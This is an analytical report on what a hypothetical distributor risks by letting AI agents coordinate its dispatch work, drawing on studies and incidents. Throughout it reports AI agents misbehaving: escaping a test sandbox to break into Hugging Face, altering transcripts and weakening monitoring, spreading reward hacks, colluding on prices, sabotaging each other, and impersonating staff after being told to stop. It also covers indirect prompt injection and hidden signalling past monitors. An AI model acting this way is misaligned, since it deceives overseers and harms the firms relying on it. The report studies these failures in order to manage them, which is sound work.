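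An incident at OpenAI suggests that AI agents' written reasoning can be very useful for monitoring even when it is imperfect. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitoring was not running at the time, so OpenAI was judging its own tool in hindsight.

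Written reasoning may be getting less informative, though. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A newer model might therefore plan better routes for the distributor while its written reasoning reveals less about how it chose them.

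### What interpretability can show

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model from its internal activity as well as its words. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These carry the information the model works with, but a person cannot read that information directly from the numbers.

For years Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to explain all the mechanisms inside a model. That has proved difficult, and in December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith and colleagues (2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Henry quotes their view that most existing techniques work poorly with large models, complex environments, long chains of thought and agentic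 behaviour, conditions that fairly describe a coordinating agent's work.

Translating activations into words has worked better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation in ordinary language, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about it.

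Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was in a test but its written output did not mention this, and they confirmed these findings by independent methods. But the training does not directly reward true descriptions, so a fluent description can contain mistakes. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors models in use with tools that translate activations into text, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

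Some researchers remain hopeful about understanding the parts of a model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises work by the company Goodfire on neurons, the small units that make up these models. Removing 92% of the neuron activations, starting with the weakest, raised a standard measure of prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons also had a single identifiable role. If a small part of a model accounts for most of its performance, people have less to explain. Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether this holds for their closed models.

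Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would not help the distributor much at present, because they need the model's activations, which a customer who rents a model does not normally receive. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers could use them, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions for several popular open models. The firm would then have descriptions of individual steps in the model's processing, but it would still have to find out which steps caused an assignment and how 20,000 assignments came to fit together.

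### When agents' messages stop being readable

A coordination system often consists of several agents, and the messages between them can become unreadable too. Reid and colleagues call this legibility collapse. Today's agents write to one another in ordinary language largely because their models learned from human text. If training or use rewards speed and low cost, shorter formats have an advantage, and agents keep using whatever worked before, so the change can happen without anyone intending it.

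An invented example shows how agents' messages might become unreadable to staff. In January the agent at warehouse 7 sends "Two refrigerated loads are late, please hold van 31 until 10:40." By March it sends "7R2 hold31 1040", which a dispatcher could still work out. By June it sends "as 14 May, +20", and the meaning depends on an earlier exchange that both agents have in memory. The trace contains every message, but the dispatcher can no longer follow the conversation.

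Agents' short codes become a problem when they drift and nobody keeps a key to their meaning. Hardly anyone can read a barcode by eye either, but a published standard explains what it means. Reid and colleagues see the greatest danger in open networks, where no company is responsible for keeping messages readable. Inside one firm, the distributor can require every handover to state the sender, task and objective in plain fields, though these may still leave out what actually drove the decision.

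Messages can also look normal and carry a hidden signal. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o agents playing repeated two-player games developed the kind of signalling strategies that secret coordination would need. Rewording each message in transit blocks many such signals but not all. Hidden signals are harder to catch than ordinary drift, where a dispatcher can at least see that a message makes no sense.

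When a system is hard to understand, the firm mainly cannot tell why it acted as it did. The firm also predicts the system's behaviour less well, because if it knew the real reason for an assignment, it could guess when that reason would no longer apply. Unreadable messages also hide part of what the system did, because an auditor cannot tell what information each agent had.

### Knowing how the parts fit together

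Even if the distributor could read every line of the trace and every stated reason were true, it might still not understand the plan.

An example with three drivers and three routes is enough to show this. The table gives the minutes each driver would need for each route. The hospital route uses the refrigerated van, which Ben is not certified to drive.

| Driver | Coast | City | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
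| Asha | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Ben | 90 | 50 | Not certified |
| Carla | 80 | 70 | 40 |

The agent sends Asha to the coast, Ben to the city and Carla to the hospital, which takes 150 minutes in total. Asha's assignment looks odd on its own because she is the fastest driver for the city. But if she went there, Ben would have to go to the coast, and the total would rise to 170 minutes. Asha goes to the coast because Ben is slow on that route, but a record of her assignment might not mention him.

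If Carla's certificate expires, Asha has to take the hospital route, Carla goes to the coast, and the best possible total becomes 180. Asha's route therefore depends on Carla's certificate. With three drivers and three routes, a person can compare all six arrangements. With twelve of each, there are about 479 million, and the distributor has 400 drivers.

Software can rerun a plan with one fact changed and show how the plan changes, but someone has to know which fact to change. The plan also includes things the agent did not do, which the trace may not record. For example, a van left idle until noon could be a waste, or the agent could be keeping it free because the ferry with the frozen goods is often late.

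*Architectural Innovation* (1990), by Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark, explains why people miss connections between parts. Henderson and Clark studied companies that made equipment for printing circuits onto silicon, and separated component knowledge (how each part works) from architectural knowledge (how the parts work together). Firms store much of their architectural knowledge in habits, such as who talks to whom and which problems people look out for. These habits work well until the connections change, which people may not notice because each part still looks familiar.

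This happened at Kasper Instruments, whose machines lined up a patterned mask with a silicon wafer and pressed the two together for printing. Newer machines left a tiny gap between them. The parts were much the same, but the mechanism that set the gap now mattered far more and affected the rest of the machine. Kasper's engineers examined Canon's version and dismissed it as a copy of their own. When customers complained about Kasper's machines, the engineers blamed customer error. Kasper eventually left the industry.

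A dispatcher at the distributor who rang warehouse 7 every morning got the day's news about vans and also stayed aware of what the warehouse needed from everyone else. When an AI agent takes over, the vans, drivers and pallets look the same, but the connections between them may be different. A manager who inspected each warehouse separately could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

Firms often buy things they could not make, and this need not be reckless. In *Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm* (2001), Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt used the case of aircraft engines to study how much such firms have to know. Engine makers relied on outside companies for control systems as these moved from hydraulic and mechanical parts to digital electronics, but they kept their own experts in the systems. They needed this expertise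 because the technologies in an engine advanced at different speeds, and a change in one part could affect others unpredictably. Brusoni and colleagues think a firm can rely much more on its suppliers when the technologies advance at similar speeds and have predictable effects on one another.

A coordinating agent looks more like the engine controls. A supplier may update its model several times a year, while the distributor's warehouses hardly change in a decade, and a new routing pattern can leave a distant depot short of drivers. The comparison is imperfect because an engine maker can hire control engineers, but the distributor will never understand the model as well as its developer does. The distributor can still know its own dependencies and employ someone who understands agents well enough to question the supplier. However, staff may lose that knowledge once they stop doing the work.

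A firm that lacks structural understanding may still know what the system did, but not why the plan as a whole took its shape. This is the main obstacle to judging whether another plan would have been better. For example, someone who doesn't know about the ferry will count the idle van as waste. The lack of understanding also makes it hard to predict what adding a thirteenth warehouse would disrupt.

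The distributor may have had little of this understanding before it bought the agent. Each dispatcher knew one desk, and perhaps nobody knew how all 12 fitted together. Installing an agent gives the firm a reason to write its dependencies down, and the trace gives it a starting point. Reid and colleagues, for example, recommend mapping how information flows between agents. A distributor that did this carefully could understand its business better than it did under the dispatchers.

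### Are human managers any easier to audit?

People who favour delegation can fairly reply to much of this that dispatchers often could not explain their decisions either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but when asked for their reasons, no one mentioned the position. If people can be that wrong about their own choices, a firm should not expect perfect explanations from software, which at least leaves a fuller record.

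Managers can still learn more by questioning people than by questioning AI agents, though the difference is smaller than they might think. A dispatcher's explanation may be a rationalisation, but dispatchers often know things that never reached the records, such as which customer keeps the gate locked until eight. A good dispatcher also objects to a bad plan without being asked. An engineer can ask an agent the same question in a hundred wordings and compare the answers, which would be impractical with a dispatcher. But each answer is new text that may not reflect what caused the earlier decision. Jenkins and colleagues also warn that a confident account from an agent can make its supervisors too trusting.

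An AI agent's decision is easier to replay than a human dispatcher's. With the same model, instructions and stored inputs, engineers can roughly recreate the original situation with one fact changed, whereas a dispatcher would remember what followed. Reid and colleagues note that two runs from the same starting point may end differently, so the engineers would need many runs. They would also need the old model. After the July break-in, investigators had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model involved, and Henry reports that OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. That was a research model not intended for production. A supplier may keep its commercial models for longer, but the distributor cannot count on it.

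An agent's incentives are harder to compare with a human dispatcher's. An agent has no bonus to protect and no relatives among the drivers, which removes some ordinary causes of unfair assignments. But training can leave it with tendencies that distort its records much as self-interest would. The agents in the July incident researched ways to alter their own transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. The evaluation group METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones. Fear of dismissal restrains a dishonest dispatcher, but an agent faces no real consequences for breaking the firm's standards. A supplier that charges for each action also earns more when its agent takes unnecessary steps.

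A customer who loses a shipment will hold the distributor liable whether a dispatcher or an agent misrouted it. Internally, the firm can discipline a dispatcher but cannot make an agent accountable. It may also have to work out which of several companies supplied the faulty part of the system. Reid and colleagues also describe harms that no single step caused, because many reasonable actions combined badly. Committees of managers produce such harms too, but an investigator can interview the members one at a time.

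The strongest argument for keeping people may be that they make different mistakes from one another. Suppose each of the 12 dispatch desks independently has a 10% chance of mishandling a public holiday. At least one warehouse will then fail on 72% of holidays, but the chance of all 12 failing together is one in a trillion. If one agent plans for all 12 warehouses and has the same 10% chance of a mistake that affects them all, every warehouse will fail on one holiday in ten and none will fail on the rest. Both arrangements average 1.2 warehouse failures per holiday.

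Real dispatch desks are less independent than this, because they share training and a manager. A single agent is also easier to correct, since one repair fixes all 12 warehouses. A garden furniture distributor might reasonably accept an occasional terrible holiday in return for many good ones, but a hospital supplies distributor might not.

A second model is only a limited check on the first, because models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. A firm that replaces 12 dispatch desks with one model therefore cannot recover all the lost variety by buying a second.

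## Failures that look like normal operation

The distributor would easily notice if all 12 warehouses failed on a public holiday, or if an outage stopped the agent altogether. It is much less likely to notice an agent that keeps running on wrong information about the business, because every van still has a driver, every driver still has a route, and nobody works beyond the legal hours.

This kind of failure can begin at any step in the cycle that the agent repeats all day. The agent receives records of orders, stock, vans and staff. The harness and the model use some of these to build a description of the business, the model assigns tasks, and the harness sends out the instructions. Reports of what happened then come back as new records.

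### What the records leave out and let in

Suppose a loader at warehouse 7 spends the first 20 minutes of every shift restacking pallets so that each van's first delivery sits nearest the doors. Nobody asked her to do it and the software has no field for it, so the records show only that she is slower than the loaders at warehouse 4. An agent that assigns staff by recorded output might move her to another job. Drivers would lose ten minutes at their first stop, and the records would show slow drivers but nothing linking the delay to the loader. A dispatcher who ate lunch in the warehouse would probably have avoided this mistake, though one in a distant office could have made it too.

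Other records contain text that outsiders wrote. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) describes a helpdesk agent that reads a customer's email, checks the shipping status and drafts a reply. The email might contain wording planted to steer the agent, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. The shipping service might also return old data. A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so a line such as "priority customer, dispatch first" in a delivery note could move an order up the distributor's queue. The early dispatch would look normal because some orders leave early every day.

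False reports can do similar damage without giving the agent any instruction. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout gave false reports at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so it could detect false ones by looking for contradictions. At higher rates of false reports, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Claude Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Even if the distributor's partners don't lie to it, a haulier's system that always reports "on schedule" would have much the same effect.

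### Deciding what matters

The distributor's systems might produce 3,000 messages and status changes overnight. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so software has to select and rank the messages. Ranking a brake warning on van 31 above a new gate code at a school is a judgement about which matters more. Managers used to make such judgements when they chose what to mention at the morning meeting. Dorsey and Botha describe managers as routers of information, which makes this part of the job sound more mechanical than it is.

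A bad ranking is hard to spot because all the information the agent receives can be true. If the gate code ranks too low to reach the model, a driver waits outside the school for 25 minutes and the record reads "delay at customer".

Splitting information among several agents can lead to worse decisions. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held facts that should have led the group to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Human committees also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. The result supports the distributor's decision to use one agent with one set of records, provided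 that the deciding fact reaches that agent.

### Meeting the target and missing the aim

The distributor wants its customers to have their goods when they need them. This is hard to measure, so it asks the agent to maximise the share of deliveries that arrive within the promised slot.

At three o'clock, a van is running behind with ten deliveries left. Two are already late, but the driver can still make the other eight on time. Making the two late deliveries first would cause three more to be late, while leaving them until last would keep all eight on time. The second plan scores better because the measure counts only whether a delivery is on time. The agent therefore has no reason to hurry a delivery that is already late, even if a clinic has been waiting since noon for the medical supplies in it.

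Some dispatchers would have done the same to meet a target. But the clinic would have rung the dispatcher, who might have decided differently the next time. Unless someone turns such calls into data that affect the agent's score, the agent will keep leaving late customers until last while the on-time figure improves.

### Instructions that lose something on the way

When one agent passes work to another, the second may fill gaps in the request by guessing. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes an accurate request to a booking agent but leaves out the departure city and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, so it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A form with required fields would have stopped the booking until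 someone supplied the missing details. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents.

An agent can also mistake a request for an authorised instruction. Suppose one of the distributor's agents is only allowed to suggest overtime, while another is allowed to grant it. If the first agent sends the second a request, the second might treat it as approved and grant the overtime. The rota would look normal, and an agent with the right permission would have granted the overtime. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority at every privileged action, since a request from another agent does not prove that anyone authorised it.

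### When the agent produces its own evidence

Customers of warehouse 9 want 60 pallets of bottled water a week. Last month the warehouse had only 40 a week and sold them all, so the agent forecasts sales of 40 and sends 40. The warehouse sells 40 again. The forecast appears perfect, but the distributor is losing 20 pallets of sales every week, or 1,040 a year. Customers who find no water buy it elsewhere, so the sales records don't include their demand.

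If a distributor's AI agent rates a driver as slow and gives him the awkward routes, his times will appear to confirm the rating even if it is wrong. The agent's decisions affect the data that the distributor would use to judge them, so the records may look consistent for a year while the agent repeats the same mistake.

An agent can create a record of something that never existed. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file store. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The agents ran on models from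 different developers, so using a mix of models did not by itself stop the error from spreading.

### How one error becomes many

On the morning of the 10th, a frozen food supplier writes that its lorry for warehouse 7 is "delayed to 12". The supplier means noon, but the agent records the 12th. To cover two days without deliveries, the agent moves six pallets from warehouse 4 to warehouse 7. Warehouse 4 is now short, so the agent sends it pallets from warehouse 9, which ties up a refrigerated van and delays a hospital delivery until the afternoon. Each step is a sensible response to the one before, and the trace looks like a good response to a shortage. At noon the lorry arrives, and the cold store at warehouse 7 has no room for its load.

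A simple formula shows how far such errors can spread. Suppose each error causes m further errors on average. The first error causes m more, those cause m × m more, and so on, so the average total, including the first, is:

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

This holds only when m is below 1. At 1 or above, each round brings, on average, at least as many errors as the last, and the total grows without limit. The right-hand column below shows what happens if a check at each handover stops half of the further errors, which halves m.

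| Further errors per error (m) | Average total from one error | Average total with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.9 |
| 1.2 | No finite limit | 2.5 |

If each error at the distributor causes an average of 0.9 further errors (m = 0.9), 100 misread delays lead to 1,000 errors in all. If the agent misread only 50, the total would fall to 500. Stopping half the errors from spreading would cut it to about 180. When activities depend closely on one another, checks between them can therefore prevent more errors than a more accurate model would.

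Chains of errors vary widely in length. If further errors occur independently and at random (following a Poisson distribution) with m at 0.9, about 56% of first errors lead to at most one other, and a minority of long chains raises the average to ten. A manager who examined a handful of errors could easily conclude that errors at the distributor do little harm.

Slack keeps m low. A spare van or a few extra pallets can absorb a mistake before it affects anyone else, but the organisation bought the agent partly to run fuller vans and hold less stock. Frequent replanning can also spread errors faster. Suppose m is 1.2 and errors spread at that rate each time the agent replans. An agent that replans every hour turns one error at seven o'clock into about 10 by noon, while one that replans every quarter of an hour turns it into about 225. But the faster agent can also repair the plan sooner once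 the lorry arrives and someone corrects the date.

Real errors do not follow the formula exactly. The distributor makes only 20,000 assignments a day, so no more than that can go wrong in a day, and m changes with the time of day and the state of the stock. Few firms could say what their own m is. Paduraru and colleagues propose a related measure, the share of claims in a trace that lack supporting evidence but still influence later steps, but have not yet reported results from using it. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

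### A shop with an AI manager

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, have observed some of these failures on a small scale. In 2025 they put an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Under its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it had to make a profit by stocking popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a heavy loss.

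In the second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent got newer models, customer records, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. It also got a manager, another AI agent that set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Under the manager, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale. The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It would have looked very successful in a report that covered only discounts. Anthropic thought the shop might have made money despite its manager.

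Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when two supposedly separate checks fail for the same reason. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. In another incident, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted on the manager's name. The shopkeeper agent accepted the claim and ended up announcing that a human colleague had become chief executive.

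Procedures helped more than the manager did. Before quoting for a new product, the shopkeeper agent had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Its quoted prices and delivery times increased but became more realistic. A third agent, which only designed and sold merchandise, also did well, which Anthropic attributes partly to its clearly separate role.

The distributor can learn very little from this shop's error rates. The shop was tiny, the models are now old, and many of the customers were trying to trick it for fun. Anthropic and Andon Labs also changed several things during the same period, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. The lesson about the manager applies better to the distributor, because two agents built on the same model can share weaknesses in a business of any size.

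### A store and a café

Andon Labs has since given agents whole businesses to run. Fortune (2026) describes the structure as a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer communications and logistics. People do the physical work, and Andon Labs formally employs them.

At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent named Luna received $100,000 and an instruction to open a store and make a profit. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that in April the store had far too many candles and no price tags. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a more instructive failure that took months to emerge. Luna had written an attendance policy and then stopped applying it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory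 for its own rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out.

Anyone who read only Luna's messages might have thought it was a patient manager. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. Patience may have been the better policy, but Luna had lost track of the rule rather than deciding against it.

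A café in Stockholm had similar trouble with its agent, Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000. Human baristas still made the coffee (Brooks, 2026, *The barista is human*). According to Landymore (2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*), Mona arranged electricity, internet access, outdoor seating permits and job advertisements. It did worse at day-to-day ordering. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed this to the context window, because Mona no longer took old orders into account once they fell outside it.

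Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Another failure would have been harder for the baristas to see, and to an official it would have looked like ordinary email. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee and, after being told to stop, did so again in another employee's name.

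Neither business had made a profit when journalists last reported on it. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more. This is weak evidence against AI coordination, because new shops and cafés often lose money under human managers too, and Andon Labs did not give a person the same budget for comparison. Andon Labs describes the café as a controlled test for exposing failures, not a commercial venture.

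A firm can learn more from the mistakes than from the losses. The distributor has a proper stock system, so it could prevent repeated orders like Mona's by making the agent check past purchases. But its staff could miss six unnecessary pallets in a large warehouse, because they would look like ordinary stock. The baristas could see the eggs on the counter, and they put the strangest purchases on a shelf they named the Hall of Shame.

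### Cheating that spreads through accepted work

Agents can also learn bad habits from one another's work. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the check. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests whether it spreads, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance.

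Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Agents cheated if they made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

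The figures below come from several of the experiments, all with the model gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work from teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

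The AI reviewer worked well, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could still see how to pass the faulty test. Agents also seemed to treat acceptance as a kind of permission. Even without any cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with only 4 of 68 who had an empty team record and no such sentence.

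The timing of a warning made a large difference. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat while the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated. When the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% did.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see six neighbours' unlabelled code. One planted agent cheated in every round. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. With warnings, it reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Copying may not explain all of the increase, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, without seeing any cheating.

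The effect did not carry over when the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, where none of the 3,055 cheated. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70% against 32%) when they continued in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. A firm might therefore reduce the carry-over by starting new tasks with fresh agents.

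The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result is a poor basis for buyers to rank suppliers.

At the distributor, a similar problem could begin with an agent that records late deliveries as "customer absent", because absences do not count against the on-time target. If the software accepts the entries and other agents can read them, the practice might spread through all 12 warehouses while the on-time figures improve. This would combine the main elements of Vaid's experiments, which were a flawed check, automatic acceptance and a shared record.

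The percentages probably would not carry over. Vaid's agents could never pass all the tests honestly, whereas most deliveries can arrive on time. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But agents can also find cheats without a researcher planting one. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents writing mathematical proofs. One found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved statement became trivially true, and the checking program accepted the result. The platform automatically saved accepted proofs to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the false ones.

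In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also used exploits that other agents had suggested. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that nobody yet knows how strongly these suggestions influenced them. The agents probably found their shared message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence.

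### How far the firm's control reaches

A firm's options for dealing with these failures depend on whose agents are involved. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, distinguish three settings by the rules that bind every agent in an interaction.

| Setting | Who governs the agents | Basis for trust | What the distributor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | Knowing where each agent came from | Change any agent's instructions and permissions, or stop it |
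| Federated governance | Several organisations share a set of rules | The shared rules and whoever runs them | Control its own agents and invoke the rules against others |
| Open environment | No common authority | Checking each counterparty, or no trust at all | Control its own agents, limit or refuse contact, and support public standards |

The distributor's own warehouse agents fall under singular governance. Reid and colleagues use this category even when a supplier runs the model, because they treat the firm and its supplier as jointly deploying one agent. On this view, the distributor has authority over the whole system, though it may still need the supplier to make a change.

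Agents can work against one another even when one organisation has authority over all of them. In another experiment, Anthropic asked three copies of a model to convert the same piece of software, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents began to sabotage one another's work, for example by disabling accounts or disguising their own programs. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, but in most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never resolved.

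The distributor could create a milder version of this conflict by accident. If the sales department's agent moves stock closer to customers and the finance department's agent moves it to the cheapest warehouse, pallets may travel back and forth with valid paperwork each time. Under singular governance, a manager who notices can fix this by changing one agent's instructions. But the firm has to remain able to notice such problems, and OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its own agents had weakened the monitoring of their work.

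Federated governance would apply if the distributor hired outside vans through a marketplace with common rules. The hauliers' agents would then serve the hauliers' interests. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same product at the same wholesale cost, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. If the hauliers' agents did the same, the distributor would see several similar quotes, as it would in a competitive market. It could not inspect those agents, so it would have to ask the marketplace operator to investigate.

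The distributor can end up in an open environment without choosing to. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers changes once those customers send their own agents. These agents may all respond to a shortage in the same way. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and no other means of coordinating, the agents set up programs that tried to get their jobs through 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. The distributor could limit how often each customer may ask for a delivery slot, but it could not make the customers' agents take turns.

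The misread lorry delay could pass through all three settings in one morning. When the lorry arrived at noon, the distributor could correct the date and cancel its own transfers of stock. If its agent had booked an outside van, the distributor would need the haulier to release it from the booking under the marketplace's rules. If customers' agents had seen warehouse 7 listed as short of frozen food and bought from a competitor, the distributor could not reverse those purchases.

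## Taking the work back after an outage or a change of supplier

If the distributor's agent stops at ten in the morning, every van, pallet and driver is still there. But a loader at warehouse 9 doesn't know which pallets belong on which van, and a driver who has finished her route doesn't know where to go next. Both could guess, but guesses can conflict. For example, two warehouses might each send their only spare van to cover the same route. Work that depends on other work therefore slows or stops.

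Companies have lost coordination functions in this way before, with much older software than AI agents.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

Southwest Airlines cancelled 16,900 flights over Christmas and New Year 2022 and stranded more than two million passengers (U.S. Department of Transportation, *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown*, 2023). Southwest put its costs at more than $1.1 billion before the $140 million penalty (Fortune, 2023). The department waived the last $11 million of the penalty in December 2025, partly because the airline had invested in its network operations (Fortune, 2025).

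A winter storm shut down most of Southwest's flights at Denver and Chicago Midway, and the disruption spread to other cities. Andrew Watterson, the airline's chief operating officer, explained why to the US Senate in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023). A quarter of Southwest's flight crews start from those two airports, and they generally work three-day sequences of flights. A crew that could not start in Denver on Thursday left flights in other cities without a crew on Friday and Saturday. Schedulers had to find replacements while more flights were being cancelled, and they fell behind. The scheduling software kept working, but it could not reassign crews without current schedules, and nobody could update those fast enough.

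Falling behind does so much damage because the software ends up planning with out-of-date information. Suppose changes arrive at 300 an hour and schedulers can enter only 200. After eight hours they are 800 changes behind, and a new change waits four hours to reach the software.

Murray (2023), president of the pilots' union, gave the same hearing a harsher account. Pilots spent hours on hold trying to reach the schedulers. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers instead of flying, and the airline flew 517 empty planes to get aircraft and crews back into position. Almost all of the cancelled flights had a captain and first officer when Southwest cancelled them. The union had its own quarrel with management, but Watterson had also told staff during the crisis that aircraft were available and the technology could not match crews to them.

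Other airlines used the same crew-scheduling product in the same storm without trouble, according to Murray. Southwest rearranged its aircraft with a separate program that took little account of crews, so some recovery plans did not fit the available crews.

On 26 December Southwest stopped trying to catch up and cancelled two-thirds of its flights for the next three days. It moved crews and aircraft to where it needed them and returned to a full schedule on the 30th. In the invented example, cutting changes to 100 an hour would clear the backlog in eight hours. Murray complained that such blunt cancellations separated still more crews from their planes, but they left the schedulers with a problem they could solve.

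### Delta Air Lines, July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled Windows computers around the world. Delta's chief executive said the airline had to reset 40,000 servers by hand (OPB, *Delta’s CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million*, 2024).

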